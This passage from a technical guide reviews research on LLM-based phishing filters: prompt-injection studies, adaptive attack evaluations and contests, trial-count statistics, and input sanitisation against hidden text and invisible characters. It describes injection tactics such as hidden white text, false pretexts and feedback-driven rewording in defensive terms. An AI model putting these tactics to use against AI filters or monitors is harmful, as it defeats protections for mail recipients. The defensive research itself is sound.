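Recall varies widely between models and test sets. *Can MLLMs Detect Phishing?* (2025) found that GPT-5 missed 71.5% of the phishing messages in one set, while Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 1.0%. On another set, GPT-5 missed 15.6%. For every model and set, accuracy and the miss rate add up to 100%, which means that the sets contained no legitimate mail. A model that flagged everything would have had a perfect score, so Gemini's result can't show that it would make a good filter. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) reports that the system prompt can also change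 a model's error rates.

### The case for "substantial hardening"

The claim that current models need "substantial hardening" comes from *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, published in December 2025 by Najmul Hasan and colleagues. They built a testing framework called LLM-PEA and used it on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3. These were models of 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse. The emails came from a public collection, which the researchers turned into five datasets:

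- a balanced set of 1,000 phishing and 1,000 legitimate emails
- an imbalanced set of 20 phishing and 180 legitimate emails
- 189 phishing emails that GPT-4o had reworded in professional language, chosen from emails that all three models had originally classified correctly
- 1,134 emails made by adding each of six prompt injections to those 189 reworded emails
- a multilingual set of 9 phishing and 170 legitimate emails, translated into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi

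They also added one of the injections to the 1,000 original phishing emails from the balanced set.

The researchers compared three styles of prompt. The structured prompt listed five signs of phishing, such as urgent language and requests for sensitive information. The zero-shot prompt asked only for a classification. The chain-of-thought prompt told the model to work through a list of signs step by step before answering.

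With the structured prompt, accuracy on the balanced set was 95% for GPT-4o, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 88% for Grok-3. On the imbalanced set, precision ranged from 34% to 84% and recall from 65% to 100%, depending on the model and the prompt. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was highest for the zero-shot prompt (0.793) and lowest for the structured prompt (0.657).

A set with 20 phishing emails is too small to settle which prompt is best, and some of the results don't fit the description of the test. A recall of 97.5%, for example, would mean the model caught 19.5 of the 20 emails. Averaging over two runs would explain this, but Hasan and colleagues describe single-pass tests.

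Claude Sonnet 4 with the zero-shot prompt had the highest precision, 84%. This corresponds to 16 phishing emails caught and 3 of the 180 legitimate ones wrongly flagged, a false positive rate of 1.7%. At those rates, precision in the 100,000-message example would be about 33%. Even this result is well above the 0.1% limit on false positives, and no attacker was trying to mislead the model.

The attacks had modest effects. The table shows the share of phishing emails that each model classified as safe.

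| Model | Reworded emails | Original emails with one injection | Reworded emails with each of six injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.2% | 4.2% | 1.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.7% | 1.3% | 2.9% |
| Grok-3 | 0% | 12.3% | 1.6% |

The single injection told the model that its task had changed. The other five used tactics such as a supervisor's order or a claim that security systems had verified the sender. The results for the 1,000 original emails are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report how many each model missed without the injection. Grok-3 made errors on 12% of the balanced set, so many of the 12.3% it missed with the injection could be emails it would have missed anyway.

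Claude Sonnet 4 missed 12.7% of the reworded emails without an injection and 2.9% of those with one. GPT-4o's misses fell from 4.2% to 1.1%. The injections seem to have helped both models, perhaps because a legitimate email rarely contains an order to classify it as safe. Only Grok-3 did worse with injections, going from no misses to 1.6%.

In the only test by Hasan and colleagues that combined several attack methods, two of the three models had fewer misses than with rewording alone. This result fits poorly with their argument that hardening is needed particularly against combined attacks.

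They also present a precision of 1.00 under injection as a finding, but those datasets contain no legitimate mail, so a false positive was impossible. Their conclusion puts attack success at 10–40%, but the highest rate in the rewording and injection tests is 12.7%. The only results near 40% are false positive rates on translated mail, which don't measure attack success.

None of this shows that the models were safe to deploy. Hasan and colleagues didn't revise their injections after seeing how the models responded, so a determined attacker would probably do better. But they tested no defences, so their results don't show how much hardening would help or how much would be enough. The claim may well be right, but the attack results do little to support it.

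### False alarms on translated mail

The most serious result for deployment is that all three models wrongly flagged more legitimate emails after translation, even without an attack. Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly flagged 2.4% of them in English and an average of 24.1% after translation. The other two models had higher error rates in English, and those rates also rose with translation.

| Model | English | Bangla | Chinese | Hindi |
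|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.0% | 12.9% | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.4% | 30.6% | 17.1% | 24.7% |
| Grok-3 | 24.1% | 44.1% | 44.7% | 41.2% |

The increase for Claude Sonnet 4 is too large to be chance. The model wrongly flagged 4 of the 170 legitimate emails in English and 52 when the same emails were in Bangla. At a rate of 24.1%, a filter would raise almost 24,000 false alarms a day if all the mail in the 100,000-message example were in these languages.

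Each language had only 9 phishing emails, too few to measure recall precisely. Every model caught 8 or 9 of them in every language, but even a model that caught all 9 could have a true recall of only about 72%, so these results can't show whether translation helps phishing get through.

It is also unclear how well the false positive rates apply to mail originally written in these languages. The researchers translated English emails, and a translation can sound unnatural. Their structured prompt lists stylistic irregularities as a sign of phishing, so a model following it could mistake an awkward translation for phishing. Ordinary business mail written in Chinese might cause fewer false alarms.

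Virus Bulletin's product tests report how much of the spam in each language each add-on caught, but the samples are tiny. Coro's product, for example, stopped 45 of 46 messages in Spanish and 1 of 3 in Hebrew. The tests give no false positive rates by language. An organisation that receives mail in several languages therefore has to test each language separately, and showing a false positive rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 legitimate messages in each language with no errors.

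## Testing against attackers who adapt

A filter can meet its error limits on ordinary mail and still fail when someone tries to mislead it. If the filter quarantines the invoice email, the attacker can reword it and keep sending new versions until one gets through. An attack is adaptive when the attacker revises it based on how the defence works or responds. Testing with a fixed set of attacks, such as the six injections Hasan and colleagues used, shows only how a filter handles those attacks.

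*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. A team that wants to know how well its filter will hold up therefore has to test it against attackers who adapt to it.

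### A test procedure

The team starts by writing down what the attacker knows, can change and can observe, because the result depends on all three. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example for AI agents that browse the web. Its attacker knows how the defence makes decisions, including the prompts it uses. The attacker can change the wording and appearance of a pop-up but not the user's task or the model, and gets up to 10 rounds of feedback.

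An email attacker controls the message, the sender's domain and the pages behind the links, but not the system prompt or the filter's reputation records. The team should assume that the attacker knows which product the organisation uses, since public DNS records often reveal it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) specifies a stronger attacker, who knows the exact policy the defence enforces.

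Next, the team collects phishing emails that the filter already catches, so that its ordinary misses don't count as successful attacks. An LLM can give different verdicts on the same email, so the team should run the unaltered emails a second time. If 10 of them get through on the second run, about 10 of the later successes may be due to chance.

The team then adds attacks to these emails. The attacks should cover each aim that attackers have shown so far, including giving the model commands, planting false evidence, padding the email and breaking the model's output. The altered email must still be able to deceive its recipient. Otherwise a tester could delete the fake invoice, get a "safe" verdict and count the attack as a success even though the email is now harmless. Zhang and colleagues similarly required a revised pop-up to keep its original theme and exactly one button.

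When an attack fails, the tester revises it and tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts, and records how many attempts each success took. The tester can be a person or another model, but a weak tester will make the filter look safer than it is. Google tests its Gemini models as email agents, and Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* says weak attacks "do little to inform us" about a system's susceptibility.

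The team should keep some families of attack out of this process until the end. For example, it could tune the filter against commands and false evidence, then test it once against padding. Holding back a random selection of emails isn't enough, because variants of the same attack would end up in both the tuning and test sets. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for comparing defences against prompt injection, found that defences effective on one benchmark often failed on others. Once the team has used the results to improve the filter, the next test needs a new family of attack.

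Refusals, unreadable answers and timeouts all count as failures. Injected text can cause such failures, as the experiments on phishing websites showed. When the model gives no verdict, the filter must either deliver the message or hold it. Delivering it lets the phishing through, but if the filter holds everything the model can't judge, attackers can fill the quarantine with mail that someone has to sort.

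The team also has to run legitimate mail through the same version of the filter, because a defence can reduce attack success just by making the filter flag more mail of every kind. *SecFid*, which tested AI models that process documents and other content, found that the most secure defences dropped between a quarter and a half of the content they should have kept. The legitimate mail should include messages that resemble attacks, such as real training exercises and newsletters about prompt injection.

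Suppose a team has 3,000 legitimate emails and 1,000 phishing emails, 950 of which the filter catches. The team alters those 950 to try to get them past the filter, adds a defence, and then tries revised attacks on the same 950.

| Result | Before the defence | After the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails judged safe | 190 of 950 | 19 of 950 |
| Refusals, unreadable answers and timeouts | 19 of 950 | 38 of 950 |
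| Attack success rate | 22% | 6% |
| Recall under attack | 74% | 89% |
| Legitimate emails wrongly flagged | 3 of 3,000 (0.1%) | 45 of 3,000 (1.5%) |

A team that counted only the "safe" verdicts would report that the defence had cut attack success from 20% to 2%. The reduction is less than fourfold when the other failures are included. Recall is still below the 95% limit from the earlier example of an organisation that receives 100,000 messages a day, where false alarms would rise from 99 to 1,485 a day.

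If the team tries several attacks, it should report the highest success rate as well as the average. If nine attacks never work and a tenth works 40% of the time, the average is 4%, but an attacker who finds the tenth will use only that attack.

### What adaptive tests found in 2026

Several evaluations from 2026 support the finding by Nasr and colleagues, though the size of the effect varies a lot. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful fixed attack on each defence with the most successful adaptive one. The average attack success rate across defences rose from 21.7% to 41.8% on the small model Qwen3-4B, and by 11.5 percentage points on Llama 3.1 8B, another small model. Some defences that did well against fixed attacks failed up to 50% of the time against adaptive ones.

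Zhang and colleagues measured much higher success rates for adaptive attacks, averaging about 92% across 21 defence configurations. An attack succeeded if the web agent completed the attacker's goal, such as downloading a file. The attacks used pop-ups that contained ordinary-looking requests and hid the harmful destination behind a button, so the defences had no openly malicious instruction to find.

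Human attackers can also adapt. In a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and at least one attack succeeded against each model (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*).

Leading models have since improved so much that older tests reveal little about their remaining weaknesses. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that less than 1% of attacks reused from the Gray Swan competition succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, built a stronger adaptive attacker out of AI models and tested it on 100 simulated tasks in which an assistant uses software tools. An attack succeeded if it made the assistant call a tool unrelated to the user's request, with almost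 exactly the details the attack required.

The table shows the share of tasks in which each model resisted every attempt. The attacker ran on Gemini 3.8 Flash in the first column of results and on the more capable Gemini 4 Argon in the other two.

| Model under attack | Weaker attacker, 150 attempts | Stronger attacker, 150 attempts | Stronger attacker, up to 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
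| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3% | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon would have had a perfect score if testing had used only the weaker attacker and stopped at 150 attempts. Against a better attacker making about twice as many attempts, it failed in a third of the tasks. Results also differed greatly between models, and the three at the bottom of the table, all with openly available weights, failed in almost every task.

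These figures probably overstate the risk to a complete product. The researchers switched off the defences that Google runs outside its Gemini models. They also chose harmless goals for the attacker, so a model had no reason to refuse a request as dangerous. In a separate test with openly malicious goals and Google's other defences switched on, an adaptive attacker limited to 25 attempts succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 cases.

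*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence configurations against more than 20,000 adaptive attacks designed to make a model reveal secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. The only defence that held was a check in ordinary application code, which searched the model's answer for the secrets before the user saw it and let none through in 15,000 attacks.

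An email filter can use this kind of check for only part of the problem. Code can search the model's answer for a known password, but it can't check a verdict of "safe" the same way, because the correct verdict is what the model was asked to find.

### LLMail-Inject, a contest on a simulated mailbox

*LLMail-Inject* (2025) reports the large test whose setting is closest to that of an email product. Its organisers ran a two-phase public contest to attack a simulated email assistant, in which 839 participants made 461,640 attempts.

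The assistant read a user's mail and could send email through a software tool. Participants wrote an email to the user and tried to make the assistant send an unauthorised message. In the easiest of four scenarios, the assistant summarised two emails, one of them from the attacker, and in a harder version it summarised ten. In the other two, it first searched the mailbox for relevant messages, so the attacker's email also had to turn up in the search. In the last scenario, the attacker also had to get the assistant to include confidential budget figures in the message it sent.

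The assistant ran on one of two models, Phi-3-medium or GPT-4o mini. Participants knew which defence they faced. After each attempt, they learned how far the attack had got, such as whether the assistant had retrieved the email and whether a defence had detected it. They could then change the email and try again.

The organisers compared four defences, as well as all four together:

- Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from its instructions
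- Prompt Shield, a text classifier trained to recognise prompt injection
- a second LLM acting as a judge of whether an email contains an injection
- TaskTracker, which looks for signs in the model's internal activity that its task has changed

Text classifiers caught 60–68% of the attacks, while the LLM judge caught 99.4%. The judge had a 0% false positive rate on synthetic legitimate mail, but it wrongly flagged 5% of 1,000 real emails from the Enron archive. The classifier flagged none of those emails, and all the defences together flagged 10%.

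The judge's 5% is about 50 times the limit in the 100,000-message example, and the 10% for all the defences together is about 100 times. The classifier's zero is more encouraging, but with zero errors in 1,000 emails, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. The judge's rate is too high for an organisation to quarantine every message it flags, but the organisation could use the judge only on mail that is already suspicious, or let its flags trigger further checks.

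The difference between synthetic and real email matters when building a test, because synthetic emails tend to contain fewer odd requests, pasted fragments and abrupt orders to colleagues. The Enron archive contains real email, but it predates AI assistants, so it can't show how often a detector would flag a modern email that discusses prompts.

### Replaying old attacks on newer models

The current version of *LLMail-Inject* also tests newer models by replaying a subset of the contest's attacks. Of these, 58% succeeded against GPT-4o, 47% against GPT-5 mini and 32% against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions. These rates are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't specify which attacks it replayed, and the most successful attacks would give much higher rates than a random sample of all 461,640.

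Whether an attack succeeds depends heavily on the setup. In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, Cheng and Tsao (2026) took the successful attacks from the first phase, removed duplicates, and replayed the remaining 22,899 against GPT-5 mini in OpenClaw, an open-source platform for AI agents, with no added defence. Only 649 (2.83%) succeeded.

Two tests of the same model with attacks from the same contest gave success rates of 47% and 2.83%. Cheng and Tsao, who got the lower figure, replayed only attacks that had already worked in the contest, so prior success alone doesn't explain the higher one. The instructions to the model, the available tools and the way the software presents the emails may all have contributed to the difference. Within Cheng and Tsao's test, the rate ranged from 1.46% in the easiest scenario to 7.13% in one where the assistant searched the mailbox. An organisation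 can't take either overall figure as an estimate for its own system, even if it uses GPT-5 mini.

Neither replay was adaptive. The participants had written their emails to defeat Phi-3-medium and GPT-4o mini, and nobody revised them after GPT-5 mini resisted. A low success rate in a replay therefore shows that old attacks have stopped working in that setting, but new ones may still work.

*LLMail-Inject* also tried 500 newly generated attacks, of which 90 (18%) succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini and 10 (2%) against GPT-5.2. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, so the choice of model matters. But 2% is still high when an attacker can send thousands of emails.

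### What changes when the target is a verdict

All of these tests measure whether an attacker can make an assistant take an action or reveal information. A filter judges the message instead, and several differences affect how far the results apply to filters.

As in the Gemini tests, attackers in the contest had to trigger a tool call. That is harder than changing a filter's verdict, so the contest could understate the risk to a filter. An attack that only slightly influences the model might be enough to change the verdict on a borderline message.

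An attacker can also use methods against a filter that would be useless against an assistant. A false pretext, such as the training-exercise claim, gives the filter a reason to deliver the message, though it wouldn't give an assistant any reason to send anything. The detectors in the contest looked for injected instructions, so the judge's 99.4% doesn't measure how well it recognises a pretext.

Other differences favour the filter. An assistant reads mail to help its user, but a filter reads it to find deception, which may be why injections seemed to backfire on two of the three models Hasan and colleagues tested. The contest's participants could fill their email with whatever text worked on the assistant. A phishing email also has to persuade a person, which limits what the attacker can write unless they hide the text meant for the model.

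Finally, tests of an assistant's actions are easier to score than tests of verdicts. Software can record whether an assistant sent an email to a particular address, but scoring verdicts requires mail that someone has already labelled correctly.

Some of these differences would raise the filter's error rates and others would lower them, so the rates have to be measured on the filter itself. The methods still apply, and so does the evidence that performance against fixed attacks poorly predicts performance against adaptive ones.

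### How many trials a test needs

Suppose a team makes 300 independent attack attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n attempts is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With n = 300 and p = 1%, the chance of seeing no failures is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A filter that fails once in every 100 attempts would pass this test about one time in 20. At the usual 95% confidence level, the team can say only that the true failure rate is probably below about 1%. The limit of 3/n for false positives came from the same calculation.

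A success rate below 1% may sound acceptable, but the attacker can try many times. The chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 0.25% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9975¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 92%. At the 2% rate that the generated attacks achieved against GPT-5.2, an attacker would need about 150 independent attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success.

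| Success rate per attempt | Attempts without a success needed to rule out a higher rate | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | more than 99.9% |
| 0.25% | 1,200 | 92% |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 63% |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 10% |

A team would need to make many thousands of attempts without a single success to be confident that an attacker with 1,000 attempts would probably fail. Few teams can do this by hand, which is one reason to automate the attacks. The table also shows why a test can establish only that a filter's failure rate is below some limit for the kinds of attack tested, not that the filter is secure.

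### Why real attempts are not independent

Both calculations assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Real attempts violate this assumption in ways that can help either the attacker or the defender.

If an attacker sends 1,000 copies of one email, the filter will probably treat most of them alike, so either nearly all get through or nearly none do. The copies are closer to a single attempt than to 1,000 independent ones. The chance that every copy is blocked is therefore higher than the formula suggests, and so is the chance that every copy gets through. Similarly, a tester who adds one piece of attack text to 300 emails tests that text thoroughly but has not run 300 independent attacks.

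An attacker who learns from failures can succeed more often than the formula predicts. Results from Kurakin and colleagues allow a rough check. Gemini 4 Argon withstood 150 attempts on 87% of the tasks. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, it should have withstood 320 attempts on about 74%, but the actual figure was 66%. That would fit an attacker that improved with practice. But for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, the formula predicts 8% and 10%, close to the actual 6% and 10%. With only 100 tasks, some of the difference for Argon may be chance.

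How fast an attacker learns depends on what the system reveals. Google uses three automated methods to attack Gemini. Two of them receive a probability of success after each attempt, which shows when a change has helped slightly even though the attack still fails. The third uses only the text the model produces.

Kurakin and colleagues tested how much feedback helps an attacker by showing or hiding the reasoning that the target model wrote before its answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood all 150 attempts on 61% of the tasks with its reasoning visible and 73% with it hidden. For Gemini 4 Argon, the figures were 92% and 100%. Hiding the reasoning helped, but the attacker still succeeded on more than a quarter of the tasks against Gemini 3.8 Flash.

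Someone attacking an email filter usually sees even less. They may learn only whether a test message reached an inbox they control, not how close a blocked message came to passing. The operator can keep it that way by not telling senders why a message was blocked and by leaving risk scores out of the headers of delivered mail. Testing also takes time. If each message took ten minutes to send and check, 150 attempts one after another would take about a day.

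That delay gives the vendor a chance to notice a series of similar messages, but an attacker can shorten it by using several accounts at once. Phishing kits such as TheMailer are already advertised with automatic testing and rewriting. An attacker can also practise on a different system, where the vendor can't see the attempts. Zhang and colleagues found that attacks developed against one web agent also worked unchanged on others, so the first message a filter receives may already be the result of many attempts elsewhere.

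## Cleaning a message before the model reads it

Input sanitisation removes or normalises hidden, encoded or malformed content before the model reads an email, so that the model receives roughly what the recipient would see. This helps against attacks that depend on a difference between what the model receives and what the recipient sees, such as a command in invisible type or newsletter text at font size zero.

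Many phishing emails contain such differences. Dalmiere, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics*, inspected 386 phishing emails that people had reported to the French organisation Signal Spam in 2024.

| Technique | Share of the 386 emails |
|---|---|
| Main text inside an image | 47% |
| Base64 encoding, which writes data as ordinary letters, digits and a few symbols | 31% |
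| Badly malformed HTML | 29% |
| Plain-text version that differs from the HTML version | 21% |
| Hidden meaningful text | 15% |
| Long hidden strings of random characters | 15% |
| Words split by HTML tags | 4% |

The emails had reached people who then reported them, so the sample may over-represent techniques that get past filters. It also contains no legitimate mail, which routinely uses Base64, for example.

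Dalmiere and colleagues also scored the emails with SpamAssassin, an open-source filter that adds up points for suspicious features and by default flags a message at 5. After adjusting for the other techniques, emails with Base64 scored about 1.9 points lower than those without it, and emails with malformed HTML scored about 2.2 points higher. These differences are twice the published coefficients because the study coded absence as −1 and presence as +1. These are associations from one filter, but they suggest that encoding may help an attacker avoid detection, while malformed HTML may make detection more likely.

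### The steps in order

Suppose the overdue-invoice email arrives with several additions. Its plain-text version contains a newsletter. An invisible character splits the word "invoice". An HTML comment and a paragraph of white text on a white background each contain text meant for the model, shown here as [HIDDEN TEXT]. The email links to the fake login page and has a password-protected attachment, with the password in the body. The visible text describes the email as part of a security training exercise.

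The filter first parses the email into its parts, which usually include a plain-text version, an HTML version, images and attachments. It should examine both text versions. A filter that reads only the plain text may see a harmless newsletter and miss the lure in the HTML. Reading only the HTML would miss any injection in the plain text, which an assistant might read later. A mismatch between the versions isn't strong evidence of an attack by itself, because some legitimate senders put only "view this email in your browser" in the plain text. The parser must tolerate broken HTML as mail programs do, or it may lose text that the recipient can see.

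Next, the filter decodes each part of the message. An attacker can encode text more than once, so the filter should repeat this step up to a fixed limit. However, a tracking code can look like Base64 and decode to nonsense. Decoding text that a mail program would leave encoded can also help the attacker by giving the model a readable instruction it might otherwise have ignored. The filter can send text decoded this way to an injection detector instead of the model.

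Unicode normalisation replaces variants of a character with a standard form. A common method, NFKC, converts full-width letters to ordinary ones, but it also turns "25 m²" into "25 m2". It doesn't convert a Cyrillic "а" to the Latin letter it looks like, so the filter needs a separate list of lookalikes. Applying that list to every word would garble Russian mail, so the filter should apply it only to words that mix alphabets. It should also keep the original form of every domain name, since a lookalike letter there may be the best evidence of phishing.

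The filter also deletes invisible characters to restore words that attackers have split with them, as in Microsoft's Unicode campaign. It must not replace these characters with spaces, or a split "invoice" would remain in two pieces. Some invisible characters have legitimate uses. Deleting the tag characters in the Welsh flag emoji would leave a black flag. Persian spelling uses the zero-width non-joiner, and many emojis depend on a similar character. The filter therefore needs exceptions for known sequences and languages.

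The next step is to remove comments and hidden elements. HTML emails use Cascading Style Sheets (CSS) to set colours, sizes and positions, and an attacker can use the same rules to make text transparent, shrink it to nothing or push it outside its box. *Too salty to handle*, a 2025 post from Cisco's threat research group, Talos, gives two examples of how hidden content can affect GPT-4o mini. When the researchers gave the model the full HTML of a phishing email, a small hidden addition changed its reading of the email's intent from "neutral" to "positive". Another changed its reading from "Request Action" to "Schedule Meeting". These are single examples on an older model, so they show that the effect is possible but not how often it occurs.

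Hidden text can also mislead software that runs before the model. In another email that Cisco Talos examined, hidden French words in an English phishing message confused Microsoft's language detection. Cisco Talos' earlier post *Seasoning email threats with hidden text salting* describes attackers using hidden text to stop parsers from extracting brand names. Cleaning should therefore come before language detection, translation and brand matching.

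Removing hidden content is the cleaning step most likely to damage legitimate mail. Some emails contain one layout for phones and another for computers, and hide whichever one doesn't fit the screen. Marketing emails often hide a preview line that the recipient sees in the inbox list but not in the opened message, so the filter should save that line separately. Microsoft Outlook also displays the contents of certain HTML comments that other programs ignore, so a filter that deletes every comment may remove text that Outlook users can see.

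The filter limits the text's length only after removing hidden material, because otherwise hidden padding could fill the whole limit. The limit guards against very long messages that slow the system down, but an attacker can place the lure after the cutoff, and a legitimate email that quotes a long thread may also be cut. Keeping the beginning, the end and the text around each link reduces both problems. The filter should also add a note for the model that the message has been cut.

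Finally, the filter lists links and attachments separately from the text. For each link, it records the words the recipient sees and the real destination. It sends attachments to the sandbox. A link to a different domain from the sender's is weak evidence of an attack, because marketing platforms such as ActiveCampaign route links through their own tracking domains. The filter can also cause problems by opening links, such as using up a one-time login link before the recipient clicks it.

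The filter sometimes has to repeat its cleaning steps. Cisco Talos found HTML attachments in which attackers had put comments between the characters of a Base64 string. The filter has to remove those comments before it can decode the string, and then check the decoded text for more hidden material.

### Keeping what the filter removes

The table shows what happens to the invoice email.

| In the original email | What the model receives | What the filter records |
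|---|---|---|
| Newsletter in the plain-text version | Text from the HTML version | The two versions share few words |
| "Invoice" with an invisible character inside | "Invoice" | The character and its position |
| Comment containing [HIDDEN TEXT] | Nothing | The comment's text and length |
| White paragraph containing [HIDDEN TEXT] | Nothing | The paragraph's text, colour and size |
| Link to the fake login page | The displayed words and the real destination | The domain's age and its similarity to the supplier's |
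| Password-protected attachment | A note that the filter couldn't open it | The file's name, type and size |
| The training-exercise claim | The claim, unchanged | Nothing unusual |

If the filter removes material without recording it, the model judges a more innocent-looking email than the one the attacker sent. Microsoft found that, outside a few flag emojis, invisible tag characters are so rare in ordinary mail that their presence is strong evidence of manipulation, so a record of them can help to block the message.

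CSS that hides content is weaker evidence. Cisco Talos searched about a month of mail for simple hiding rules and found them far more often in spam than in legitimate messages. But the search also counted invisible tracking images, and it covered only emails that customers had reclassified, which are unlikely to be typical. An organisation should measure how often each rule appears in its own legitimate mail before giving it much weight.

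The filter can give the model evidence of an attack without including the attacker's wording. For example, ordinary code can report that the email contained 80 words of white text on a white background. The filter can send the hidden words themselves to an injection detector and save them in a protected copy for analysts. If an AI assistant later summarises the filter's logs, that copy has to stay out of its input, or the hidden text may still reach a model.

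### Comparing the source with what the recipient sees

Developers can give the model an email's HTML source, text extracted from that source, or text that optical character recognition (OCR) extracts from an image of the displayed email.

| Input | What it preserves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| HTML source | Link destinations, styles, comments and hidden text | Gives the attacker the most space for text that the recipient can't see |
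| Extracted text | Wording, in a short and cheap form | Misses text in images and may include hidden text |
| OCR of the displayed email | Visible text, including text in images | Costs more, makes reading errors and loses link destinations |

OCR is useful because it can read text inside images, and 47% of the emails in Dalmiere and colleagues' sample put their main text in an image. Microsoft says that Defender can take a picture of a message and analyze the text in it. But the model also needs the link destinations, so a picture can't fully replace the other inputs.

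Comparing extracted text with OCR text can reveal hidden content even when the filter doesn't recognise the trick that hid it. Betts, Biddle and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Content Concealment in Email*, tried this on spam from 2003 to 2018. They removed the HTML tags and CSS to get one list of words. Then they displayed each email in the Chromium browser, took a screenshot of the full page and used OCR to get a second list. If A and B are the sets of different words in the two lists, the Jaccard distance between them is

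1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

that is, one minus the number of shared words divided by the number of words in either set. Suppose an email displays 40 different words and hides 10 others. The distance is 1 − 40/50, or 0.2.

The researchers then checked 984 emails by hand and found concealed text in 370 (38%). The average distance was 0.22 for these emails and 0.07 for the rest. They chose the sample to cover different years, lengths and distances, so the 38% is not an estimate of how common concealment is in spam. They tested no legitimate mail, so the false positive rate is unknown.

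Small changes are harder to find this way. If the attacker alters only one of the 40 words with a hidden character, the lists share 39 of 41 words and the distance is about 0.05. That is below the average for emails with no concealed text, because OCR errors also create differences. Betts and colleagues found words disrupted this way in 186 emails, so the filter still has to look for invisible characters directly.

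Tiny and faint text causes a different problem because there is no sharp line between visible and hidden. Text colour was the most common way to hide text in the sample (264 emails), followed by text size (218), often 3 pixels or less. OCR might read pale grey text that a person would overlook, and the comparison would then show no difference. It might also miss a small but legitimate footer, which the comparison would then flag as hidden. A full-page screenshot also includes text below a long blank space, where a recipient is unlikely to look. The attackers in the fake document-sharing campaign put their paragraph of small grey type there.

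Checking the CSS alone isn't enough either, because an element can inherit its colour from a container far above it in the source. White text that is invisible on a white background may also be readable on a blue banner. A rendering engine can work out the final colour, size and position of each piece of text, which the filter can then compare with its background. The filter still needs a threshold for what counts as readable.

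Live mail would be harder to compare than the research sample. Betts and colleagues excluded 1.26 million of 3.3 million HTML emails because they loaded content from a web server, which could have changed since the attack or shown different images to different visitors. They later excluded about 135,000 emails with instructions specific to Outlook or Internet Explorer. They warn that OCR may require too much computation for real-time filtering. A filter could reduce the computation by using OCR only on emails that contain large images, hidden elements or other suspicious features.

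### Correcting spelling and splitting words

Some attacks alter the text visibly, such as by writing "acc0unt" for "account" or running two words together. Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, tested whether correcting spelling and splitting joined words would help. They trained five kinds of conventional classifier on 96,000 legitimate and 24,000 phishing emails. To imitate deployment, they then tested the classifiers on 22,458 legitimate and 4,491 phishing emails, mostly from later years. All the legitimate mail came from the Enron archive.

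The researchers gave one version of each classifier text that had undergone basic cleaning, such as converting it to lower case and removing numbers. For the other version, they also applied spelling correction and word splitting. They then altered about 500 phishing emails using four automated attack methods that inserted, deleted, swapped or replaced letters. Two of these, DeepWordBug and TextBugger, are established methods, and a third, Pruthi, imitates typing errors. The researchers developed the fourth, which also used lookalike letters.

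The table gives results for a small neural network that represented each email by the average of its word vectors. It did best on unaltered mail. The percentages cover only emails whose altered versions had misled the classifier before cleaning.

| Attack | Caught after basic cleaning | Caught with spelling correction and word splitting added |
|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 58 of 318 (18%) | 366 of 412 (89%) |
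| TextBugger | 115 of 277 (42%) | 257 of 408 (63%) |
| The researchers' own attack | 61 of 276 (22%) | 340 of 382 (89%) |

The Pruthi results aren't reliable enough to include. For one classifier they repeat the DeepWordBug figures exactly, and for others the counts don't add up.

The denominators also differ, because DeepWordBug initially misled the version trained on corrected text more often (95% of attempts, against 69%). If the classifier still caught, after cleaning, every phishing email on which the attack had failed, overall recall under DeepWordBug was about 78% with the extra steps and 40% without them, a large improvement that still left more than a fifth of the phishing undetected.

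The extra steps made the same classifier worse on unaltered mail. Recall rose from 90% to 93%, but precision fell from 83% to 77%. Those figures imply that the false positive rate rose from about 3.6% to 5.5%. On the deployment mail, four of the five classifiers that used these word vectors had lower F1 scores with the extra steps, although Kulal and colleagues conclude that the steps consistently improved performance.

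The attacks were also a weaker test than the adaptive ones described earlier. They targeted the classifier, and the researchers cleaned the emails only after the attacks were finished. An attacker who knew about the spelling correction could choose changes that survived it. TextBugger altered more than half the words in an average email, so many of the messages might not have convinced a person.

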